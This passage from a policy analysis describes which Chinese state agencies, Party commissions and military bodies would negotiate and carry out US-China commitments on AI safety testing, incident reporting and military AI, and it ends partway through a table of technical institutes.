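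Sheehan admits that he doesn't know how much these connections matter in practice. They might even cause delays if He and Ding disagreed. No published document specifies when the other ministries must defer to the NDRC. The Ministry of Finance has little to do with AI, but it might also share the lead because one of its vice-ministers, Liao Min, reportedly helped set up the dialogue.

The NDRC still looks like the best choice for broad talks on civilian AI. The Foreign Ministry would bring more diplomatic skill but has less influence over the relevant agencies. The CAC knows more about testing, but its strengths are narrow, and Sheehan would have it lead a working group instead. An NDRC delegation with a CAC working group on testing would include both the coordinator and the regulator, though neither could speak for the military.

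### Following one promise through the system

If China promised that its developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release, the standards committee under the CAC would most likely write the tests, because its risk framework already covers biological misuse and MIIT's institutes could help. The Ministry of State Security would probably want a say in any test of hacking skills. It is less clear which agency would handle tests of whether a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. None of the main AI agencies specialises in biology, and Asia Society finds that China's AI testing institutions do not seem to have built the links with biosecurity experts that the US government's testing centre has.

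The drafters would also have to decide how much help is too much. A strict threshold could keep a leading Chinese model off the market while American competitors sold theirs, so MIIT and the NDRC would care where it was set. If they and the CAC could not agree, a vice premier or a Party commission would have to decide.

The CAC could then order the test by making it part of filing. Rewriting the 2023 measures would involve all seven signatories, so it would probably be quicker to change the technical standard that companies have to meet. The results would go to the provincial CAC office and on to Beijing, as they do now. The security ministries would very likely object to sending them to Washington, because a report on how a model fails also shows how to attack it. The CAC might be able to confirm that a test had taken place and describe the method, but the Americans would have to take the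 result on trust.

Blocking a release is the part China could do best, at least for an ordinary chatbot. The CAC can decline to accept a filing, and under the 2023 measures the authorities can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct serious violations.

The promise would be much weaker for a model that a company uses only internally. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a developer could use its strongest model for months to write code or run AI research without filing anything. MIIT's rules on devices would not apply either, and the police inspections in 2026 covered models and services that were already filed or registered. Ethics review might cover such a model, but the company's own committee would usually examine it first. The NDRC's plan to have developers report incidents would help only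 after something had gone wrong. To cover internal use, China would need a new rule or the general AI law that it has yet to pass.

A company that releases a model with open weights publishes its parameters as files that anyone can download, run and alter, and no regulator can recall the files once people have copied them. The 2023 measures regulate services, so posting the files probably does not require a filing by itself. If another Chinese company builds a public service on the model, it has to complete its own registration and security assessment, as the Ministry of Public Security's bureau stressed in December 2026, but a user in another country does not.

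Releasing a model to the whole world is also an export, so MOFCOM might be able to close this gap, but its October proposal is deliberately lenient on open models. It leaves out technology that is already public, and new open-source releases would get automatic licences, which Xinhua describes as close to immediate. The controls would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through an app or over the internet, because the model itself stays where it is. The ministry presented these exceptions as support for open-source development, one of the Chinese industry's strengths. For the promise to cover open weights, MOFCOM would have to withhold the automatic licence until the CAC had seen the test results, and the two agencies have announced no such arrangement.

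## The Party commissions above the ministries

When Chinese ministries disagree, someone who outranks them has to settle the dispute. For many subjects, that is a commission under the Communist Party's Central Committee. The Party has never published an official list of these commissions, according to *Divergent Implications for Xi’s Power From New Party Regulations*, a 2025 Jamestown Foundation analysis by Hope, Johnson and colleagues. The online encyclopedia Baidu Baike lists ten, and Xi headed five of them at the time of the analysis.

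Many analysts think China makes its most important AI decisions at the level of the Party commissions. Sheehan writes that the Party holds the real political power and exercises it through its own reporting lines and Party committees inside state bodies. Asia Society considers the key question to be which officials and agencies can explain frontier AI to Xi in terms he will act on.

The simplest reason to take this view seriously is that Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, who chair the two commissions closest to AI, outrank the ministers who deal with it. Both sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, and none of those ministers do. The Party has also moved work from the government to the commissions. In 2018 it upgraded several "leading groups", including those for foreign affairs and cyberspace, into commissions. In 2023 it created commissions for finance and for science and technology to replace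 coordinating bodies under the State Council.

The commissions leave the national AI plans to the State Council and the detailed rules to the ministries and regulators. A commission might well decide whether China should discuss model testing with foreigners, but it would probably not choose the tests.

### Four commissions with a stake in AI

| Commission | Chair | Office | Stake in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
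| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Cai Qi | The CAC | Online content, data security, testing of public AI services |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Ding Xuexiang | Inside MOST | Research priorities and funding, self-reliance in key technologies |
| Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Xi Jinping | A Party office outside the ministries | Strategy towards other governments |
| Central National Security Commission | Xi Jinping | A Party office outside the ministries | Threats to the state and the Party; little is public about its work on AI |

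Cai ranks fifth in the Party and directs its General Office, which makes him in effect Xi's chief of staff. In June 2026 he also became head of the Central Party School, which trains senior Party officials, as Ma reported in *Xi Jinping’s ‘chief of staff’ Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm*. Because Cai sits above the CAC, Asia Society expects the agency's warnings about AI to reach the top leadership quickly.

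Ding ranks sixth and is also executive vice premier. He spent nearly two decades in materials research and science administration, according to *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (Goodrich, 2024). His commission approves large research projects, some funding rules and the plans for regional technology centres. Science minister Yin Hejun directs its office, which receives twice-yearly progress reports from the ministries on their projects and circulates news of scientific developments at home and abroad to the commission's members. According to MacroPolo (2024), the commission sets the agenda and MOST's specialists carry it out.

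Goodrich found almost no public mention of this commission in connection with AI, though he thought it was almost certainly involved behind closed doors. Ding himself speaks about AI in public, and in April 2026 he called for both self-reliance and open international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026).

The Central Foreign Affairs Commission has existed in one form or another since 1958. It appears to be the "central leading body" that the Foreign Relations Law puts in charge of strategy and coordination. Wang Yi became director of its office in January 2023 and returned as foreign minister that July, so he could take a request from the ministry to the commission himself. The commission was also represented in the Chinese delegation at Geneva in 2024.

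Outsiders know least about the Central National Security Commission, which Xi founded and Baidu's list of ten omits. Cai became a deputy director of its general office in 2014, according to Flanders-China's *Cai Qi appointed President Xi's Chief of Staff*, and Asia Society lists him as still holding a position there. The commission would be a natural place to assess frontier models as a threat to national security, but this is a guess based on its name and membership.

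The 2026 dialogue also involves the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission. Xi chairs it, Premier Li Qiang is vice chair and Vice Premier He Lifeng runs its office. AI is not its main subject, but the first round of the dialogue took place within the trade talks that He Lifeng leads. He Lifeng can therefore reach Xi without going through the Foreign Ministry or the CAC.

### One organisation with two names

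The Cyberspace Administration of China is both a state and a Party body. The US-China Business Council's directory entry, *Cyberspace Administration of China/Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021), lists its two Chinese names. One identifies it as the government's national internet information office and the other as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. Zhuang Rongwen has directed the administration since 2018.

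The CAC's state name gives it legal powers. Hope and colleagues note that Party commissions have no legal means of enforcement, so a commission that wants to bind a company needs a state agency to issue the rule. The CAC also gets political weight from its Party name, because a ministry that resists it may also be resisting a member of the Standing Committee.

The CAC was weaker when it served only a leading group, which Xi set up in 2014. The group borrowed staff and resources from the ministries. When the Party turned it into a commission in 2018, DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* predicted that the commission and its office would depend less on the ministries and have more authority over them, but that centralisation would not be absolute. Seven bodies signed the 2023 rules for generative AI, which suggests that authority was indeed not fully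 centralised.

Zhuang also has a third post, as a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why the CAC began by regulating what chatbots may say. More recently, in December 2025, he said the CAC would also tighten its oversight of AI safety under the next five-year plan, according to MLex's *China plans tighter cyber, AI oversight under new five-year strategy, official says* (2025).

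The CAC's double identity clearly helps an American negotiator, because a concern raised with it can reach Cai without going through the State Council. But the CAC's answers may be hard to interpret. If its engineers favoured an exchange on testing methods while its leaders waited for a political decision, the Americans would see only a delay.

MOST now has a similar double role, though Sheehan describes it as only gradually turning towards the Party.

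### How a proposal becomes an instruction

No known public document describes how China approves the instructions for a delegation to AI talks. Outsiders can infer the likely process from the treaty rules, how agencies make AI policy at home, and what the science commission's office does.

The table traces a hypothetical request by the United States that its warnings on the new incident line go to a Chinese office that can order a company to act. It separates what sources document from what they only make likely.

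| Step | Documented | Inferred for the incident line |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry makes a proposal | The Foreign Ministry drafts treaties, alone or with another department | The Foreign Ministry or the NDRC drafts a plan for staffing the line |
| Other agencies comment | Agencies issue most AI rules jointly; Sheehan reports that the NDRC coordinates AI policy | The CAC, MIIT and the security ministries say what they would accept, and the drafters bargain with them |
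| A commission's office prepares the decision | The science commission's office reviews projects and circulates papers to members | The foreign affairs office does the same for the plan and sends unresolved disputes upwards |
| The leaders decide | Officials must report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Central Committee | Xi, or a senior leader acting for him, approves the plan even though it is not a treaty |
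| The delegation receives instructions | A person who signs for the state normally needs full powers | The delegation learns what it may discuss and concede, and refers anything else back to Beijing |

The third step has the least evidence to support it. Goodrich's examples concern laboratories and research money, and an office that handles foreign affairs may work quite differently. The path could also be much shorter, because He Lifeng might take the plan straight to Xi and tell the ministries afterwards, especially if a summit was close.

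If the table is roughly right, American officials could save time by sending a proposal well in advance and naming the Chinese bodies they think it affects, since some of those bodies might not be at the talks.

### The April 2025 study session

The Politburo holds a study session about every six weeks. An outside expert gives a lecture, the members discuss it and Xi speaks. The session on 25 April 2025 was the second on AI, after one in October 2018. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 meeting, Paul Triolo of Asia Society describes such sessions as a chance for experts to inform the leaders and for Xi to show the bureaucracy what he wants.

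Xi spent most of his speech on development, according to the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He asked for breakthroughs in basic research and for advanced chips and software that China itself controls. He wanted companies to lead innovation and industry to adopt AI widely, with government help in computing power, data, finance and education.

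Xi then said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for faster work on laws and ethical standards. He also asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. He ended with international cooperation, stressing help for developing countries and the early creation of global rules.

Specialists disagreed about how much of a change the passage on risk marked. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, noted that safety got a whole paragraph where such documents usually give it a sentence or two, but they thought the speech strengthened existing policy rather than redirecting it. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed since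 2018. The summary did not mention large language models or artificial general intelligence, and the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was known for computer vision and pattern recognition.

Wagner and Zhou's reading seems the safest. Xinhua published only an edited summary of the speech, and the summary names no particular danger. Xi may have been thinking of biological weapons, lost jobs or political unrest. Still, the request for monitoring and early warning is specific enough for officials to act on, and ChinaTalk found it much more detailed than earlier policy statements.

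The order of topics in the speech gives some idea of which promises the leaders would approve easily. An official who wanted a channel for reporting AI incidents could quote Xi on early warning and emergency response, but one who wanted to hold back a leading Chinese model would have to explain why this did not conflict with most of the rest of the speech.

Later statements kept the same order. At a State Council study session in February 2026, Li Qiang called for progress in AI technology, industry and applications (Xinhua 2026). In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, Concordia AI described that spring's planning documents as mostly continuing earlier policy, with a focus on spreading AI. It thought the most notable addition was the explicit language on AI governance in the government's annual work report. On 30 July the Politburo called for the AI Plus plan to go ahead and for a better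 system of AI governance, according to Sina News.

### What the commissions can settle

The Party commissions have the rank to settle disputes between ministries. The science commission reviewed and approved the Ministry of Finance's rules on central funding for local research, so it can influence how a ministry spends money. The evidence of their influence over AI is weaker, because the leadership gave the coordinating role to the NDRC, which has ministerial rank, rather than to a Party commission.

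In 2024, Chinese agencies also debated whether to create an AI safety institute like those abroad, and Sheehan heard that they competed over who would own it. The result was an association of existing institutions, which people told him came under the NDRC. This form looks more like a compromise among the agencies than a deliberate choice by someone above them.

The Party has since tried to define what commissions are for. In June 2025 the Politburo reviewed regulations on how they work. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025), the commissions' official purpose is to strengthen the Central Committee's unified leadership over major initiatives. The same meeting warned them against taking over other bodies' functions. Hope and colleagues thought that Xi could have been tightening his control over the system, or that other leaders could have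 been using formal procedures to restrain him. Either way, the warning suggests that a commission should direct the ministries and leave the detailed work to them.

The commissions do not meet often. Goodrich concluded from local government reports that the science commission probably met every quarter, and Hope and colleagues noted that some commissions had met less regularly since Xi's third term began. A question that missed one meeting could wait three months for the next, which is a long time in AI. But a small group of the science commission's members can apparently do some business between full meetings, and the commissions' offices work every day. A slow answer to an American proposal would therefore more likely mean disagreement or low priority than a wait for the next meeting.

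The commissions are so secretive that, for about a year from 2023, a foreign government relying on public information could not have known who headed the cyberspace commission or the science commission. Cai took over the cyberspace commission from Xi in the first half of 2023. Beijing had still not announced the change in March 2024, when three official sources confirmed it to the South China Morning Post for *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say*. The Party founded the science commission in March 2023, but outsiders learned only in June 2024 that Ding headed it, when a news agency report on one of his speeches used the title, according to the South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*.

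The people who run the Party commissions deal with foreigners more than analysts often suggest. The commissions themselves rarely do, since China has traditionally left diplomacy to state bodies. On 13 October 2026 Ding met foreign business leaders and academics, including Apple's Tim Cook, to discuss the development and governance of AI, and invited them to support WAICO, China's new AI organisation. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) called him a vice premier and a member of the Standing Committee and did not mention his commission. He Lifeng, who also has both a state post and a Party one, negotiates regularly with the US Treasury secretary.

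An American official may thus meet someone from the commissions without the word "commission" appearing on the programme. Ding's meeting shows that he can discuss AI governance with foreigners when the leadership wants him to, although his guests were not negotiating for a government and China gives up nothing in a friendly conversation with Cook. Cai would be harder to meet, because his main posts are in the Party and he has no government portfolio that would give him an American counterpart.

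### No single owner

None of these commissions has sole charge of AI. Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design" and argues that Xi has deliberately divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders since the 2022 Party congress. Cai oversees information control and part of the security system, Ding oversees science and economic planning, He Lifeng handles trade and finance, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees industry.

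The Party had announced no change to this by early December 2026, though there were some signs of consolidation lower down. Asia Society cites reports of a leading group on semiconductors with an office at the NDRC and a separate unit for AI under Huang Ru, a microelectronics specialist and NDRC vice-chair. That would give the NDRC more staff for its coordinating role, but would not give it authority over the CAC or the security ministries. The Party could also have rearranged responsibilities without saying so, given how long it kept quiet about Cai and Ding.

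The division matters most when security and growth conflict. If the CAC wanted to delay a powerful model and the NDRC wanted factories to use it, Cai and Ding could each back their own side, and neither could give the other orders. Li Qiang outranks both, but the cyberspace commission does not report to the State Council. The decision would probably go to Xi, who would have to fit it in among the other matters only he can settle. He would also have to decide on any promise about military AI.

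## The military and its separate chain of command

Only Xi has authority over both the diplomats who would negotiate a promise about military AI and the officers who would carry it out. He commands the officers through the Central Military Commission (CMC). On paper, China has two commissions, one belonging to the Party and one to the state. They have the same members, and the Party commission holds the real power, as Li explains in *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (2026).

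Since a reorganisation that began in late 2015, the CMC has run the armed forces through its own departments and offices. Its Joint Staff Department plans operations and its Equipment Development Department buys weapons. The CMC also has a science and technology commission, separate from the Party commission with a similar name. An AI system for choosing targets would probably pass through several of these bodies before any unit used it.

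### A defence minister without forces

The Ministry of National Defence belongs to the State Council, and the minister commands no troops. He mostly represents the PLA abroad, receives visitors and speaks at conferences. The American secretary of war, called the secretary of defense until 2025, passes the president's orders to commanders in the field. When the two meet, their roles are not equivalent, although their titles look alike.

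Chinese defence ministers used to hold a seat on the Central Military Commission, which gave them some of the authority their own post lacks. Dong Jun, who became minister in December 2023, did not get a seat, so he had no part in the commission's decisions.

American officials have tried to get round this. In 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to Xu Qiliang, then a vice-chairman of the CMC. The Chinese side insisted on a call with the defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who had less power than Xu, a choice China could defend as protocol. Austin eventually spoke to Wei in April 2022.

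The Foreign Ministry is even further removed from the armed forces. Suppose its arms control officials agreed that an operator must approve each strike by an armed drone. The PLA would have to change its designs, training and orders to units, and diplomats probably see little of these. They could not find out whether the PLA had complied unless the PLA told them.

### The office that handles foreign contacts

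The CMC has its own Office for International Military Cooperation, which arranges visits and runs regular talks with other armed forces. Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese side at crisis communications talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to the Pentagon's account, carried in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Wang is deputy director of the office's bureau for the Americas and Oceania. His counterpart was Cynthia Carras, who directs policy on China, Taiwan and Mongolia at the Pentagon.

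Neither Carras nor Wang could order a ship to change course, but Carras works for a secretary who can pass on such an order, while Wang's office can only take a proposal to the CMC and wait for a decision. If the PLA joined the AI talks, Wang's office would most likely supply the delegate. He would know how to talk to Americans, but would need colleagues from the Joint Staff and Equipment Development departments to explain what Chinese weapons do.

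### How independent is the PLA?

Some American officials have suspected that the PLA not only has a separate chain of command but sometimes acts without the leadership's knowledge. If so, even a commitment from Xi on military AI would be less reliable. Three incidents come up often in this argument.

On 11 January 2007 a Chinese missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite and left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. The Foreign Ministry did not confirm the test until 23 January, several days after the White House made it public. Stephen Hadley, the US national security adviser, suggested that China's top leaders might not have fully known what their military was doing. The test embarrassed Chinese diplomats because they had been campaigning for a treaty against weapons in space, and they plainly had no explanation ready.

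But American intelligence had detected earlier trials of the missile in 2005 and 2006. A programme of that size needs years of funding and approval, and Hu Jintao, then China's leader, chaired the CMC. He may well have approved the test without knowing the date or how much debris it would make. The most likely explanation is that the leadership wanted the weapon and nobody thought to prepare the Foreign Ministry.

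The second incident happened exactly four years later, on 11 January 2011, when China's J-20 stealth fighter made its first test flight hours before Hu met Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, in Beijing. When Gates asked about the flight, Hu answered that it was a scientific test unrelated to the visit. American officials said that Hu and the other civilians in the room had seemed not to know about it. Gates said he took Hu at his word about the timing, but he also spoke of signs of a disconnect between China's military and civilian leaders.

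The aircraft test looks more like a coordination failure than the satellite test does, though a minor one. Hu would have known about the aircraft but seems to have overlooked the date of the test. He had little reason to humiliate Gates, because he was due in Washington the following week for a state visit that he wanted to go well. A deliberate snub is still possible, since photographs of the aircraft had been circulating on Chinese websites for weeks and the censors had left them up.

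After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon on 4 February 2023, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with Chinese defence minister Wei Fenghe, and China declined. Five days later the Chinese defence ministry said publicly that the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. The fact that it gave a reason indicates that the military chose to refuse the call rather than simply failing to answer it.

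Other decisions about military contacts also suggest that China's political leaders decide when the PLA talks to the US military. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the Foreign Ministry announced that China was cancelling several sets of military talks. Xi and Biden agreed to restore contacts in November 2023. The two countries' top generals spoke by telephone that December and lower-ranking officials met in January, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

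The balloon's flight may still have resulted from a coordination failure, even though the leadership chose to keep the military line closed during the crisis that followed. The flight spoiled a visit to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken that both governments had wanted, and Biden later said that Xi had not known where the balloon was.

None of the three incidents shows the PLA defying an order. The first two also date from Hu's time, when generals had more freedom than Xi allows. Today a general would be unlikely to ignore a promise that Xi had made and turned into orders. It seems more plausible that a unit would test an autonomous weapon the diplomats did not know about, soon after they had assured the Americans that China was showing restraint.

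### The arms-control talks of 2023

Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent for AI, because there too the Foreign Ministry negotiates about weapons that the PLA owns. On 6 November 2023, Chinese and American officials met in Washington for their first arms-control talks in nearly five years. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese side, and Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart led the American side.

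The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) names only those two. The American statement, as quoted in Kuramitsu's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (2023), does not mention a Chinese officer either. An officer may still have been in the room, but the PLA had no visible part in the talks.

The two governments also described the meeting differently. The Americans had stressed nuclear transparency and practical steps to reduce risk. The Chinese account listed treaties, export control, cooperation among the five nuclear-weapon states and security in outer space. A senior American official told Reuters afterwards that the Chinese had said nothing new and had given little detail about their nuclear forces, build-up or possible changes in doctrine.

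Sun may have had nothing to tell, since the nuclear missiles belong to the PLA and a diplomat was unlikely to get permission to discuss them in detail. A general might have been just as silent, because secrecy was probably China's policy whoever attended. The Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, still far fewer than the roughly 3,800 that Kuramitsu gives for the United States, and a country with a smaller arsenal has good reason to hide how many weapons it has and where they are. If the PLA sees its AI systems in the same way, adding an officer to the Chinese delegation would not by itself produce more information.

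No second round of talks followed. Hammer reported in *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control* (2024) that by 1 May 2024 China had declined another meeting and had not substantively answered American proposals for reducing risk. On 17 July Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that China was holding off on a new round because of American arms sales to Taiwan (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024). The State Department replied that tying the two together undermined strategic stability.

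Arms sales cannot fully explain the suspension. Liang lists four packages between the first round and the suspension, but two of them, worth $660 million together, came in June, after China had already said no. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, points out that Lin also complained of other American behaviour. Kulacki thinks Chinese leaders saw no sign that Washington would stop treating China as a strategic competitor.

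Kulacki also describes a Track II meeting in Shanghai in March 2024. Hu Side, a former head of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, led a Chinese group of 17. Its members told the Americans that China would never use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan. One long-standing Chinese participant said he had "lost heart" in the process. Senior officials received summaries of such experts' opinions, and Kulacki thinks these opinions very likely influenced the suspension. So although diplomats ran the talks, weapons specialists could advise on whether to continue them.

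The Foreign Ministry and the PLA do not appear to have disagreed over the suspension, since the defence ministry's own website carried the announcement, as Army Technology noted. China had gone ahead with the Geneva talks on AI in May 2024, two weeks after Hammer's report, so it was still willing to discuss some security risks. At those talks, Washington planned to raise the PLA's growing use of AI, but the PLA did not take part.

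Nuclear talks returned to the agenda in November 2026, when Xi, Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. In their declaration, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The declaration does not mention AI. The leaders set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control negotiations, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If the dialogue starts, the rank of any PLA officers who attend will show how serious China is about it.

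### What China will sign on military AI

The Foreign Ministry has had a public position on military AI since December 2021, when it submitted a paper to UN talks on conventional weapons. In the paper, the ministry asked countries, especially the major powers, to be prudent in using AI for military purposes and not to seek absolute military advantage through it. It also called for human control over weapons and respect for the laws of war.

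China's conduct since then has varied. The main test outside the UN has been a series of meetings on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), started by the Netherlands and South Korea.

| Date | Forum | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | First REAIM summit, The Hague | Endorsed a general call to action, along with the United States |
| December 2023 | UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained |
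| September 2024 | Second REAIM summit, Seoul | Attended but did not endorse the "Blueprint for Action", which about 60 countries backed |
| December 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on military AI | Voted in favour |
| February 2026 | Third REAIM summit, A Coruña, Spain | Attended but did not sign, and neither did the United States |

Chinese diplomats endorsed the text in The Hague less than two weeks after the defence ministry refused Austin's call. The two decisions are compatible, since signing a broad statement with dozens of countries required the PLA to give up nothing, while taking the call might have looked like giving way.

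China's change of position between The Hague and Seoul is harder to explain. Military objections may have played a part, because the Seoul text gave more detail on what armed forces should do. But the Foreign Ministry also had its own reasons, since it prefers rules made at the UN and had always distrusted an initiative led by American allies. Two months after Seoul, Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, so the leadership did not oppose every promise about military AI. Outsiders can learn less from the refusal in Spain, because by then Washington had also stopped signing.

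In 2018 China told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. But it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. A weapon would have to be lethal, work without any human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and be able to teach itself new functions that people had not expected. A drone that hunted targets by itself but had an off switch would fall outside this definition.

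In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones, which left more room for compromise. The test for an unacceptable weapon changed little from the earlier one. The PLA would understandably tolerate diplomats taking this position abroad.

### What PLA authors write

Chinese military writing gives some idea of what the PLA wants. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and PLA authors have since written extensively about it. They expect AI to sort intelligence, suggest plans to commanders and direct groups of drones. They also expect the side that decides faster to win, which is a reason to take people out of some decisions.

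In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts complaining of poor data, weak networks and systems that commanders could not trust. Some feared that AI could make a crisis escalate. Because officers dislike unpredictable weapons, the Foreign Ministry's language on human control may have more support in the PLA than its critics assume.

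Journal articles are still a poor guide to the PLA's orders. Academics and engineers write most of them and may exaggerate a weakness to win funding for their own research. The Pentagon published a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and updated it in 2023, so foreigners can read what it requires of commanders. China has published nothing comparable, so an American negotiator who heard a Chinese diplomat promise "human control" could not look up what a PLA unit would have to do differently.

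The newest statement on the subject is uncertain in the same way. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then, in the same interview, of "major military actions". A missile-defence system that fires by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

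China's account of the meeting does not mention military AI. In China Military Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a reprint of Xinhua's report, Xi says only that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That sentence could cover weapons, but the PLA could just as well read it as applying only to civilian uses such as chatbots. Xi and Trump each command their armed forces, so they have the authority to make this promise. But there is no sign that Xi followed it with an order, or that the two sides agreed on a text that would show what the order should say.

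### The purges

The number of officers who could help fill that gap has fallen sharply. The CMC had seven members after the 2022 Party congress. Defence Minister Li Shangfu lost his posts in 2023, and in October 2025 the Party announced that it had expelled two more members, He Weidong and Miao Hua. In January 2026 Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the Joint Staff Department, came under investigation. The state CMC dropped both on 28 August, leaving Xi and one other active member, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). China Military Online's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported that on 21 September the Politburo approved their expulsion from the Party and the military.

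Zhang and Liu were also the two senior officers whom the Americans knew best. Liu's call with the top American general in December 2023 reopened military contacts. Zhang met Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, in Beijing in August 2024. White House officials rarely meet a CMC vice-chairman, and Austin had failed to get contact at that level.

Zhang Shengmin is now the only general on the commission. The Party elected him to the Politburo in October 2026, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). His rank alone would make him a strong counterpart for negotiators, but he has made his career in political work and discipline and still helps run the military's internal discipline system. There is no public sign that he is interested in AI or in talks with Americans.

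The losses go well below the CMC. Li cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that more than 100 senior commanders have probably been removed since 2022. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that by August 2026 newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts. An acting officer whose predecessor has disappeared has little reason to suggest new ideas to foreigners, and would probably just read out his instructions and report back.

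The purges might make it easier for Xi to carry out a promise he wanted, because few people are left between him and the forces, and no rival general could quietly block it. They also weaken the idea that the PLA acts independently, since an army that independent could hardly have let Xi remove nearly all of its high command. But someone has to explain to Xi what the PLA would give up in a war by accepting a limit on autonomous weapons, and he has removed most of the people who used to give him that kind of advice.

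### The military pledge of September 2026

Xi agreed to more military contact with the United States despite the upheaval. He arrived there for a state visit two days after the Politburo approved the expulsions. When the visit ended, the two governments announced that they would speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported. Their armed forces were to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They would also keep looking for the remains of American soldiers in China.

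PLA officers seem comfortable talking to Americans once they can point to an instruction from Xi. Xi and Trump settled the principle first, and the officers met afterwards to work on it. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that a defence ministry spokesperson described the November talks in Washington as discussing how to deliver on the two presidents' consensus. The PLA used similar words about a meeting on maritime safety in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where the two sides reviewed how they were following their 2014 rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

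None of these accounts mentions a signature on the new memorandum. Profile's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026) summarises a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks in mid-November. If that is right, the first real delay came from divisions in Washington rather than Beijing.

The governments announced the incident channel for AI separately at the same summit. Neither announcement covered what would happen if an AI incident was also a military one. If a Chinese drone boat under AI control rammed an American ship, the Americans could try the military line, where an officer might have to wait for permission to answer, or the AI line, where a civilian might have no way to reach the navy. The two governments could fix this fairly easily by adding a PLA officer to the AI channel, but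 only the CMC could appoint one.

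## The technical bodies that would carry out an agreement

Engineers would have to turn a Chinese promise about AI into tests, run them and explain the results. China has people who can do much of this, but most work for committees, institutes and laboratories that have no power over companies. Little is public about these bodies' staff or budgets.

| Body | Sponsor | Power over companies | Work on AI safety |
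|---|---|---|---|
| TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards | Standardization Administration of China, under CAC guidance | None directly, but regulators can make its standards binding | AI Safety Governance Framework; standards for labelling |
| CNCERT/CC, the emergency response centre for computer networks | CAC | Works through the CAC | Organised the drafting of the framework's 2025 version |
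| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | MIIT | Advises MIIT | Testing and standards |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed | None | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework; test reports |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed | None | AI research and model evaluation |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Chinese Academy of Sciences | None | ForesightSafety Bench, a set of risk tests |
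| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Its member institutions; reportedly under the NDRC | None | Represents members abroad; runs no tests itself |

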